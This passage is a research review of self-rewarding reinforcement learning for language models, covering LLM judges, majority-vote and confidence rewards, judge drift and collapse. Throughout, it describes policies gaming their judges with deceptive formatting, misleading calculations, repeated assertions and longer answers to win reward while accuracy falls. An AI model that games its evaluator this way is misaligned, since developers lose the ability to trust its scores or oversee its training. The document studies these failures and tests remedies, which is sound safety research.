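A large gap between acceptance and accuracy requires both low accuracy and a judge that initially accepts some wrong answers, because otherwise training has no errors to reinforce. When Llama-3.1-8B served as both policy and judge, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the gap grew less than it did with Qwen3. Zhou therefore estimates the risk before training by multiplying the share of answers that are wrong by the share of those that the judge accepts. For the 4-billion-parameter model,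 the estimate is about 0.79 × 0.65, or 0.51.

### Whether the judge changed or the answers did

Grade inflation can't explain Zhou's results, because the verdict was never part of the update. Judge drift could explain them, since the policy and the judge share weights. In tests with a frozen copy of the original judge, wrong answers became more convincing at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At 14 billion, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.89.

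Zhou's other figures for the same 128 questions suggest that drift added very little. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 90.9% of its answers when 29.9% were right, so it must have accepted at least 87% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one. The frozen judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers. Either the model's own judge was frozen in both measurements, or updating it made hardly any difference.

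Zhou also had judges that were not used in training grade the answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted on the full test set, for one seed.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
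| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 0.438 | 0.552 |

Training on one judge's verdicts made the answers more convincing to all the judges, and a change inside that one judge could not have caused this. The effect was weakest for Llama, so some of the judging errors that the policy learned to exploit are probably specific to Qwen models. Others are common to all three families. Of 255 wrong answers that all three families newly accepted after training, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted before.

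Adding judges didn't fix the problem. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of the three families as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 0.41 to 0.73, with no change in accuracy. A Qwen3-14B judge not used in the reward also accepted a larger share of wrong answers, 0.85 compared with 0.56.

The clearest evidence against the explanation that training corrupts the judge comes from an experiment without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them all, and Zhou ran hidden tests to see which worked. A program picked at random passed the tests 27% of the time, and the judge accepted it about 47% of the time. Picking the program the judge rated highest out of the 16 raised the acceptance rate to about 88%, but the pass rate to only 29%. Since no weights changed, the judge couldn't have drifted and the policy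 couldn't have learned anything, so choosing the highest-rated programs was enough to select ones the judge wrongly accepted.

The best-of-16 experiment also showed how much a verdict depends on the prompt. Zhou gave the same programs to a Llama judge with a strict prompt and then with a more lenient one, keeping the judge's weights the same. Under the strict prompt, the share of its chosen programs that the judge accepted was about 11 percentage points lower than the share that worked. Under the lenient prompt, it was 72 points higher.

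All of these results are consistent with the policy exploiting the judge's errors. They don't rule out drift in the judge, but drift isn't needed to explain them. This counts against the analogy with wireheading, because the policy made the reward almost meaningless by changing what it wrote for the judge, while the judge stayed much the same.

The policy doesn't always learn to exploit the judge's errors. Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions per seed. In three seeds, the judge's acceptance rate rose by between 0.16 and 0.21 while accuracy stayed near 0.24. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. Zhou also tried an untrained Qwen3-4B judge on three of the seeds and found the same pattern. After Gemma's training, the Qwen judge accepted many more wrong answers in two seeds where acceptance had risen, and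 slightly fewer in one where it had fallen. Gemma's exploitable answers became longer, whereas Qwen's had become shorter in the earlier experiment.

The mixed outcome is only partly reassuring. To a developer without an answer key, three of the five runs would look much better than the others. If the developer picked the run with the highest acceptance rate, they would get the one with the widest gap between acceptance and accuracy, where the model accepted 86% of its answers and 23% were right.

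### Making the judge answer first

To remedy this, Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. Qwen3-4B then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute.

A judge that works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same error. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07 on these problems. The judge that was merely told to recompute accepted a share of 0.719, about ten times that limit, so the candidate's answer must have influenced its own.

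Hiding the candidate answer from the judge entirely works about as well. Zhou had the judge solve each problem blind and accepted only answers that matched its solution. This method accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. Zhou then used these blind verdicts as the training reward for the Qwen policy. Over three seeds, none of about 380 wrong answers earned a reward. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, and it had also barely changed in the control that used the answer key. For the Gemma policy, Zhou used a separate Qwen3-4B model as the blind solver, which kept the acceptance rate for wrong answers near 0.5%.

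This only helps if the judge can solve the problem, though. On the programming problems, making the 1.7-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first widened the gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. The 8-billion-parameter judge could solve more of the problems, and its gap narrowed from 0.378 to 0.227.

The maths results probably overstate how well the remedy works, for a related reason. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out as a judge, but only 21% as a policy confined to the short format. The experiment's design gave the judge this large advantage. In ordinary training the policy can reason too, and on problems too hard for it, a judge with the same weights may make the same mistakes. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the guarantee. Rewarding a match with the judge's answer would then come close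 to rewarding the model for agreeing with itself.

### Models that improved on their own verdicts

Other experiments with self-given verdicts have produced real improvement. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The judge was a fixed copy of the original model and saw only the final answer. This ruled out grade inflation and judge drift, so the model could exploit only the fixed judge's errors.

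Under three of the four judge prompts that Simonds and colleagues tried, the policy exploited the judge with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, and the reward then diverged from the true score. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the self-judged model did about as well as one rewarded by a program that checked the arithmetic, and both improved by about 20%. The self-judged model's reward required no answer key in that run. But Simonds and colleagues had refined the prompts to reduce false acceptances and used the checking program to see which ones resisted exploitation, so their choice of judge still depended on access to correct answers.

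Simonds and colleagues also tested the method on integrals. On a set of simple ones, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The policy still improved, because a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives right answers 0.8 more reward on average, so its mistakes slow training without reversing it. For Zhou's judge, this difference was about 0.31 at the start and 0.06 at the end. The share of wrong answers that Simonds and colleagues' judge accepted rose gradually during training, although some answers counted as wrong were correct and the checking program had rejected them for bad formatting.

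In the most ambitious experiment by Simonds and colleagues, Qwen wrote and solved its own practice integrals, and a fixed copy of the model judged the solutions. Qwen scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, an 8% improvement over the original model and just above the 42% scored by GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. The exam has 20 problems, so the gain is less than two problems. Progress then stopped, which they attribute to the judge not improving along with the model being trained.

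These results differ from Zhou's partly because some answers are harder to check than others. A judge can check a Countdown answer by evaluating an expression, and an integral by differentiating it, but to check the answer to a word problem it more or less has to solve the problem again. Simonds and colleagues chose tasks whose answers are easier to verify than to generate.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same approach has worked on Zhou's own dataset. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training in following instructions, whether its GSM8K answers were correct. The reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". The judge shared the policy's current weights, but training updated it only on its answers. Over six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and closely tracked a run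 rewarded from the answer key. Using a frozen copy of the judge made little difference.

Both studies used Qwen3 models with about 4 billion parameters on school maths, and both started with low accuracy, but they differed in what the policy could learn. Rentschler and Roberts let the policy write out its working, and training with a reward from the answer key also raised its accuracy above 90%. The same kind of reward raised the accuracy of Zhou's policy by only 3 percentage points. Some of the early rise in Rentschler and Roberts's study may have been superficial, since their program counted only final answers placed in a box, and a base model has to learn to box its answers. Even so, their policy could learn to give right answers, and the judge favoured them. As accuracy rises, there are also fewer wrong answers left to exploit, and the largest possible gap shrinks from about 0.7 to less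 than 0.1.

### Longer training

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off at a high level, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeatedly stating the final answer or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that such phrases exploit a tendency in the judge to agree.

Zhou had treated accuracy before training as limiting how large the gap could get, because accuracy barely changed in those experiments. In the longer run, the policy stopped giving correct answers that it could already give, which raised that limit again. The form of the reward may have contributed. With an accept-or-reject verdict, a policy whose answers all pass cannot increase its reward. With the log-probability of "Yes", an answer that the judge accepts with 99% confidence still gets a higher reward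 than one it accepts with 90%, so an empty assertion can score higher than a correct solution if the judge is slightly more confident in it.

The judge in this run changed along with the policy, so drift may have contributed. But accuracy also collapsed when Rentschler and Roberts averaged the current model's verdicts with those of three frozen models from other families. The policy again found patterns that most of the judges endorsed, which suggests that it was exploiting the judges' errors.

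A small amount of outside information prevented most of the damage. When Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They think the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithmic reward may also help. Moving the judge from 90% to 99% confidence raises the reward by about 0.1, while a wrong answer to which the judge assigns a 0.01% chance of being right scores about −9. One detected error can therefore outweigh many small gains from sounding more convincing.

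The same rise and fall occurs in larger models whose judge is a separate network. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model from Google on competition-style maths, with rewards from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen throughout. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's (about 66%), peaked at about 73%, and then fell while its reward kept increasing. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. Since the policy and the judge shared no weights, this is a clear case of error exploitation, and a developer can't avoid the problem simply by using a separate judge.

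Kenton and colleagues point out that without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot know when to stop training. To try to keep accuracy from falling after its peak, the researchers also trained the policy as a critic that argues against its own solutions before the judge decides. Accuracy then peaked at about 75%, compared with 77% when the reward came from the answer key, and held up for much longer. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments.

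## Rewarding confidence and agreement

In those experiments, the judge needed some skill to produce a grade or verdict. A developer can remove that requirement by rewarding the model for being confident in an answer, or for giving the same answer each time it sees the question. The judge is then the model's own probability distribution, so every update to the model also changes the judge.

### The rewards and their gradients

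Majority voting gives a reward of 1 for the most common final answer and 0 for any other. A log-probability reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole answer. It is never above zero, and it gets closer to zero as the answer becomes more likely. An entropy reward uses the full next-token distribution at every step. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the reward is minus the average entropy, and it peaks at zero when the model is certain of every token. In symbols:

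$$r_{\text{vote}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y)=\text{majority}], \qquad r_{\log} = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

For the log-probability reward, the judge-side term of the gradient, which changes the scores of the answers the model already gives, averages to exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

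Probabilities add up to 1, so a model can't raise the score of one answer without lowering the score of another. It can therefore increase its average reward only by changing which answers it gives, not by scoring every answer higher.

The answer-side term, which shifts probability between answers, accounts for the entire slope of the average reward, and it always shifts probability toward the more likely answer. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability p = 0.6 and the only alternative with probability 0.4, and let z be the logit of p. The slope of the average reward with respect to z is p(1−p)z, or about 0.097 here. The slope is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it, regardless of which answer is correct. This is called sharpening, where training concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured.

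The cancellation depends on using the plain log-probability. He and colleagues divide it by the answer's length, |y|, so the judge-side term becomes the gradient of the average of 1/|y|. This term would push the model towards shorter answers, but their update leaves it out because it treats the score as a constant. A majority vote over many samples has almost no judge-side gradient, because a tiny change to the weights doesn't change which answer is most common unless two answers are tied.

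### Convergence to the first majority answer

He and colleagues prove where majority-vote training leads when the model trains on a single question. They suppose that each round maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the round. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy for this objective multiplies the probability of every solution that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer has share p before the round, its share afterwards is

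$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. It approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

The result depends on measuring the penalty from the latest policy. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the share would stop at 0.64, because the objective would have the same optimum in every round. The paper's default training runs use no KL penalty, so the theorem is an idealised model of those runs.

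A real update also covers only part of the distance to the round's optimum. For this case, the main text assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises every round. These assumptions don't guarantee that the share approaches 1, since it could go from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475 and never pass 0.50. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. If that fraction is one half, the share goes from 0.40 to 0.52 to 0.64 and approaches 1. One inequality in the proof is wrong as printed because it applies a convergence rate to every round that holds only near the end. A weaker bound repairs it. Starting from 0.40 with β = 1, each update closes at least 0.4 times that fixed fraction of the gap between the share and 1.

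The assumption that the majority answer never changes is harder to guarantee. He et al. checked it on four maths problems with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. But their ordinary runs use only eight samples. An answer with a 10% share appears less than once in eight samples on average, so early votes could easily go to different answers.

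The theorem holds whether the majority answer is right or wrong. To see this in practice, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with the length-averaged log-probability as the reward. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in an answer that was already right or already wrong.

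Training can do more than this, because a trained model can be more accurate than a majority vote of the original model. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes for the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. A vote over 1,024 answers from the original model was right 51% of the time. After training, single answers were right 68% of the time.

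The extra accuracy must come from effects between questions, which the theorem leaves out. He and colleagues observed such effects directly when they trained the small model, again one problem at a time, on six problems whose highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so sharpening was already known to be able to fix them. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcing a wrong answer to one question can improve the answer to another.

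### Early gains and later collapse

Effects between questions can also do harm. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) was an early report of both the gains and the harm. In it, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 answers per question. With two sets of training problems, the model did about as well on held-out competition questions as one trained with the answer key. With the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with the answer key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

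He et al. repeated the comparison with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same 17,000 problems. Early in training, the model rewarded by majority vote was as accurate as the one rewarded by the answer key, or slightly more accurate, on three competition benchmarks. Its accuracy then fell while its reward continued to rise.

Better settings delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A small KL penalty delayed it by about 40 steps. Drawing 32 answers per question instead of 8 made the votes more reliable, yet the model collapsed sooner, within 180 steps. This suggests that random errors in the votes aren't the main cause. With the most stable combination of settings that He and colleagues found, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

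They also compared five rewards on this model, each with its own tuned settings, and the answers degraded in different ways:

| Reward | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, with no collapse in one pass through the data |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, with no collapse in one pass through the data |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
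| Average entropy per token | Repetitive text |

The formulas explain most of the differences. The probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor per token, so longer answers tend to score lower. An answer of 20 tokens at 0.95 each scores 0.36, while a more confident answer of 200 tokens at 0.99 each scores only 0.13. Averaging per token can instead favour long, repetitive answers, because once a model starts repeating itself, the next token is easy to predict and each repetition raises the average. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so neither shortening the text nor repeating it helps. In each case the policy moved towards whatever the formula overvalued, as it did with the mistakes of a model judge.

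How long the gains last depends on the starting model. He and colleagues tracked how often the majority-vote reward matched the reward an answer key would have given. Agreement collapsed by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed above 80% throughout the run for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller model that had already received supervised training on worked solutions. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. He and colleagues attribute the differences to how well a model's initial confidence tracks correctness.

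The early gains could be superficial if the model were only learning to present its answers in the expected format, and He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes part of the gain to this. But format probably can't explain the AIME result. The trained model beat a vote over 1,024 answers by 17 percentage points, and some badly formatted answers shouldn't change the outcome of a vote that large. So the gains seem real for models whose favoured answers are usually right.

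Accuracy can improve even when the majority votes on the training questions are wrong. He et al. trained a model on only 32 questions, all of which its original majority answer got wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer to every question was still wrong, but accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved. As in the experiments on single problems, sharpening a model on questions where its confidence is misplaced can still help on questions where its confidence is well founded.

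### Why one answer takes over

Sharpening a model's answers to each question separately doesn't explain why it would give the same answer to all of them. Different questions start with different majority answers, and a model that always gave each question's initial majority answer would already earn the full reward.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 questions. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few questions without changing much else. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large with 512 questions as with 32.

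Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise explanation. In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers, + and −, and the policy gives + with probability p, whose logit is z. Training draws three samples per question and rewards those that match the majority. The average update to z, called the drift, is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The last factor comes from the vote. A sampled + wins if at least one of the other two samples is also +, which has probability 1 − (1−p)². A sampled − wins with probability 1 − p², so the difference is 2p − 1. The drift always points towards the leading answer, as does the slope of the log-probability reward.

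The questions affect one another because they share parameters. Ding gives question i the logit

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where u_i affects only that question and v affects all of them. In a real network, v could be a general bias towards a particular number or format. The coupling λ sets how strongly v moves each logit.

Suppose half the questions lean towards + with logit a, and the other half lean towards − with logit −a. Their pulls on v cancel. If chance then shifts all the logits towards + by a small amount w, the questions that lean towards + pull on v with strength F(a + w), and the others pull back with strength F(a − w). If F is increasing at a, the pull towards + is now stronger, so the shift grows. F is increasing as long as |z| is below ln(2 + √3), or about 1.317, where the leading answer's share is below 79%. Ding calls this range the unstable window. Above that share, F is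 decreasing, and training shrinks a common shift.

The outcome is a race. Sharpening carries each question out of the window, but u_i moves only when training reaches question i, so with N questions it moves at 1/N of the speed. Every question moves v, so the common shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. Adding questions keeps each of them undecided for longer and gives the shift more time to grow. Let δ be the initial size of the shift and F* ≈ 0.096 the drift at the edge of the window. According to Ding, the shift takes over when the number of questions exceeds roughly

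$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

When λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, an initial confidence of a = 0.5 gives the leading answer a share of 62%. F(a) is then 0.0576, the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514, and the critical number is 4.605/(0.04 × 0.514), or about 224 questions. At a = 1, the leading share is 73%, the logarithm falls to 0.057, and the critical number rises to about 2,000. A moderate increase in initial confidence therefore lets the model train safely on about nine times as many questions.

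In Ding's simulations, which include the randomness of sampling, the transition for λ = 0.2 and a = 0.5 comes at about 100 questions, so the formula predicts trends better than exact thresholds. The critical number of questions fell slightly faster than 1/λ², as expected, because λ also affects the size of the initial shift. In simulations that started outside the unstable window, no answers changed, even though most of these runs were ten times longer than usual.

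He and colleagues found a similar threshold, somewhere between 128 and 512 questions. This isn't strong evidence for the theory, because no one has measured λ or δ in their model, and suitable values could produce almost any threshold. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding tested a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Its input was six digits, and it had to answer + if the first three had the larger sum and − if the last three did. After brief training with correct answers, it trained on the majority vote among its own answers. Ordinary versions often began giving the same answer to every input, and their accuracy on new inputs fell to 50%, the level of guessing. One of these versions did this in none of six runs with 16 training questions and in all six with 512 or more.

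Ding then built a version without the shared direction. It processes each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts one result from the other, which cancels anything that pushes all answers the same way. None of 168 runs of this version collapsed, even with 2,048 questions. When Ding added a bias towards one answer, 132 of 168 runs collapsed with a weak bias and 335 of 336 with stronger ones. The experiment is good evidence that the shared direction causes this kind of collapse, because Ding changed that direction without changing the task or the reward.

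The theory is less successful at predicting which ordinary networks will collapse. One network started with almost all its questions outside the unstable window, so it should have been safe, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Across all conditions, predictions based on the starting network were right 71% of the time, while always predicting collapse would have been right 73% of the time. Ding attributes some of the errors to the couplings between questions, which the theory treats as fixed but which change during training.

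Countering only the shared direction also failed to preserve accuracy. Ding added a bonus for giving + and − equally often, and with a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs collapsed to a single answer. But accuracy still ended near 50%, because the network learned a different rule that kept the answers balanced and was unrelated to the sums. A developer who checked only that the answers still varied would have missed this failure.

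### What delays or prevents collapse

Most measures that work either stop training from rewarding wrong answers or stop the reward from changing along with the policy. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the effect of wrong answers by leaving out every question whose majority answer was wrong. Accuracy then stayed stable. Without this masking, the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance crashed. Masking removes the incentive to give one answer to everything, since that answer gets no reward wherever it is wrong. The test identifies the cause, but masking requires the answer key, so it can't be used to train on unlabelled data.

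Wang and colleagues also developed a version that needs true answers for only 20% of the questions. Small classifiers estimate which votes are reliable and which wrong votes would distort the update most. Training keeps the votes that seem reliable, replaces those that seem most harmful with true answers and drops the remaining questions. Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way averaged 43.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.6% when trained with all the true answers and 36.5% with majority votes alone. Using true answers for a random 20% of questions and votes for the rest gave only 35.5%, so true answers were of little use while the wrong votes stayed in the training data. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment with model-written verdicts, by contrast, true answers for 10% of questions were enough to keep accuracy stable.

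A developer can also take the reward from a model that doesn't change. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority answers from the original model once and trained on those fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and performance was about as good as with votes from the changing policy. With fixed labels, a model that gives every question the same answer loses reward on most of them. But the labels don't improve as the policy does.

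Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, try to recover some of that improvement by taking votes from a second copy of the model, which is updated slowly to track the one being trained. Another version rewards answers that match the majority answer to a rephrased version of the same question. Both methods trained stably. With Qwen3-8B-Base, they reached 92.4% and 93.7% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority voting and 87.3% for training with the answer key. On the much harder AIME 2024, they scored 14.5% and 15.1%, below both ordinary majority voting (15.8%) and the answer key (17.2%).

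Both methods can still reward collapse. If a model gave one answer to everything, its answers would still match when a question was rephrased, and a copy that follows the policy would eventually give that answer too. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that the slow copy prevents collapse, because it breaks the immediate feedback between policy and reward and makes trivial solutions harder to exploit. They also slow the copy's updates as training goes on, so that it is less likely to follow the policy into a collapse.

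Choosing easier questions also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of DAPO problems where the original model's answers agreed most often, which can be selected without an answer key. This prevented reward hacking over three passes through the data, and accuracy reached about the same level as training on the whole set with true answers. Ding's theory would predict a benefit, because questions on which the model is already confident start outside the unstable window. If some labels are available, a developer can also stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several tests, and that labelling 1% of the training problems was enough to find the peak.

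The most dependable solution is a check that doesn't use the policy's probabilities, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. He et al. expect these rewards to scale better because changes in the policy don't make a proof checker less reliable. Their experiment is a weaker test of this idea, since the model itself checked whether its arithmetic expressions reached a target number. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, when the policy seemed to be exploiting the checker, and then recovered, while the true score kept rising. The average log-probability reward did much worse on the same task. But the small base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, so even an easy check depended on the prompt's wording.

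### Full reward without a goal

In one of Ding's simulations with many questions, the average reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. The simulated policy has no representation of reward and cannot predict the reward for an answer or compare outcomes, even though its results look like those of a system that has given up its task to pursue reward. It consists of one number for each question and one number that all the questions share. The training procedure computes the reward and adjusts these numbers, which strengthens whichever tendency is already stronger.

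So a model can reach the maximum reward without intending to, and a rising reward with falling accuracy isn't evidence that the model contains an internal evaluator. Sharpening fits the description of a self-reinforcing disposition, since training strengthens the leading answer because it is leading. A large language model might also represent its own confidence internally, and this kind of training might use that representation, but it isn't needed to explain the results, including the early gains. When the leading answer is usually right, strengthening it makes the model more accurate, although nothing in the model has checked the answer.

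## What happens to a judge trained in the same network as the policy

In Zhou's experiments, a frozen copy of the judge accepted more wrong answers after training than before, so the answers must have changed. The judge in the live system might have changed too. If training made it worse, that would be the closest thing in self-reward to tampering. To test whether it did, a researcher has to give the same answers to different versions of the judge.

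### Scoring the same answers with every checkpoint

To measure judge drift, a researcher labels a set of answers with an answer key or human rankings and keeps them out of training. The judge from each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) then scores the same answers under the same prompt. Only the weights differ between checkpoints, so any change in the scores beyond sampling noise is drift.

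Let F(i, j) be the share of policy i's wrong answers that judge j accepts, with 0 for the start of training and 1 for the end. The rise in false acceptances then splits into two parts:

$$F(1,1)-F(0,0)=\underbrace{F(0,1)-F(0,0)}_{\text{judge drift}}+\underbrace{F(1,1)-F(0,1)}_{\text{change in the answers}}$$

The fixed-set test measures the first part. Zhou's test with a frozen judge measured F(1,0) − F(0,0), the effect of the new answers on the old judge. A developer needs both tests because a judge can perform as well as before on old answers but do badly on the kind the policy has started to write.

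A judge can become more lenient without losing pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Suppose a judge scores right answers 0.7 and wrong ones 0.4, and later scores them 0.9 and 0.6. Its pairwise accuracy stays at 100%, but a developer who accepts every answer scoring above 0.5 goes from accepting no wrong answers to accepting all of them. Pairwise accuracy is the more relevant measure for training on preference pairs or group averages, where uniform leniency cancels out.

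### Yuan's self-rewarding loop

Yuan et al. ran a test of this kind in 2024 on Llama 2 70B, a model far weaker than current ones. They first trained the base model to answer and to judge, using 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example evaluations, each with a short justification and a grade out of 5. An earlier version of the model had written the evaluations, and they kept only those that ranked the answers the way people had. In each of the two rounds of self-reward that followed, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times. DPO then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average grade to the one with the lowest.

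On held-out human rankings, the judge's pairwise accuracy was 65.1% without training on the example evaluations and 78.7% with it. Accuracy rose to 80.4% and then 81.7% over the two rounds of self-reward. Of the 16.6-point improvement, 13.6 points came from human-ranked data, before the model had rewarded itself. The other 3 points could partly be noise, since the test set had only 541 examples. The share of answers the model graded 5 out of 5 that people had also ranked highest rose from 41.5% to 44.3% in the first round, then fell to 43.2% in the second.

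Even a small gain is interesting, because neither round trained the model on its verdicts. In terms of the judge-drift formula, learning to answer seems to have moved the judge slightly in the right direction. Yuan hypothesizes that judging is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging.

Even if the judge improves, the policy may still exploit its errors. The average length of the answers rose from 1,092 to 2,552 over the two rounds, and Yuan notes that longer answers tend to get better ratings. Members of Yuan's team also favoured the later models when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, so the gains probably weren't all padding. Yuan used Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop training, which avoided the risk of choosing checkpoints by the scores they gave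 themselves.

### Interference in a shared adapter

Batjargal and Tomuro found that training one set of weights for several roles made a model worse at writing code. They froze Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights that make up about 1% of the total. One run rewarded programs only for passing unit tests. The other added a second phase that trained the same adapter to repair failing programs and to pick the better of two.

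After five rounds, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.0822 with the added phase and 0.0024 without it, a 34-fold difference. With the added phase, the average program in the training updates shrank from 185 tokens to 95, and to 86 a round later, but it stayed near 180 without it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that neither run trained on, the model trained with the added phase solved 77.1% at the first attempt, while the model trained without it solved 79.6%, the same as before training.

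This looks like interference between tasks and isn't evidence of a corrupted judge. Unit tests supplied the reward throughout, so the model had no self-assigned score to inflate. Batjargal and Tomuro had planned to train the model to predict whether a program is correct, but they set that task's weight to zero because they feared one-word targets would disrupt code writing. The task of choosing between programs had a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for repair. They didn't measure whether the model became better or worse at judging programs, though they had plenty of programs with known test results they could have used.

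Even the evidence of interference is limited. The HumanEval difference is about four problems in a single run of each kind, and the model with the added phase also received more updates. The change in length is much clearer, but its cause is uncertain. The adapter may have moved towards the one-token answers of the comparison task, as Batjargal and Tomuro suggest. Or the repair task may have taught it to write shorter programs, since some of that task's targets were reference solutions that the model hadn't written.

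### One network with and without preference data

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It trains one model as both policy and judge on a mix of three kinds of data. Maths and coding problems came with answers or tests. For open-ended instructions, the model's own scores served as the reward. The third kind, sets of answers that people or other models had already ranked, trained the model as a judge.

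For these ranked sets, the reward was Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs the model puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the model ranks four answers and swaps two neighbours, it gets five pairs right and one wrong, for a reward of 4/6, or about 0.67. Raising every answer's score by the same amount doesn't change the reward, because the order stays the same.

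Lu and colleagues tested several mixtures with Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench, a fixed set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 57.2 |
| Problems with answers, self-scored instructions | 62.4 |
| Preference rankings, self-scored instructions | 84.7 |
| Preference rankings, problems with answers | 85.2 |
| Preference rankings only, in a separate judge | 83.6 |

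Without preference data, the judge ended only about 5 points above the base model. Lu and colleagues call this result catastrophic and conclude that self-generated rewards can't produce a reliable judge from a base model. The judge's score on safety questions fell from 65.8 to 61.4, but its scores in the other three categories rose. The problems that came with answers may account for some of that improvement, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of self-reward.

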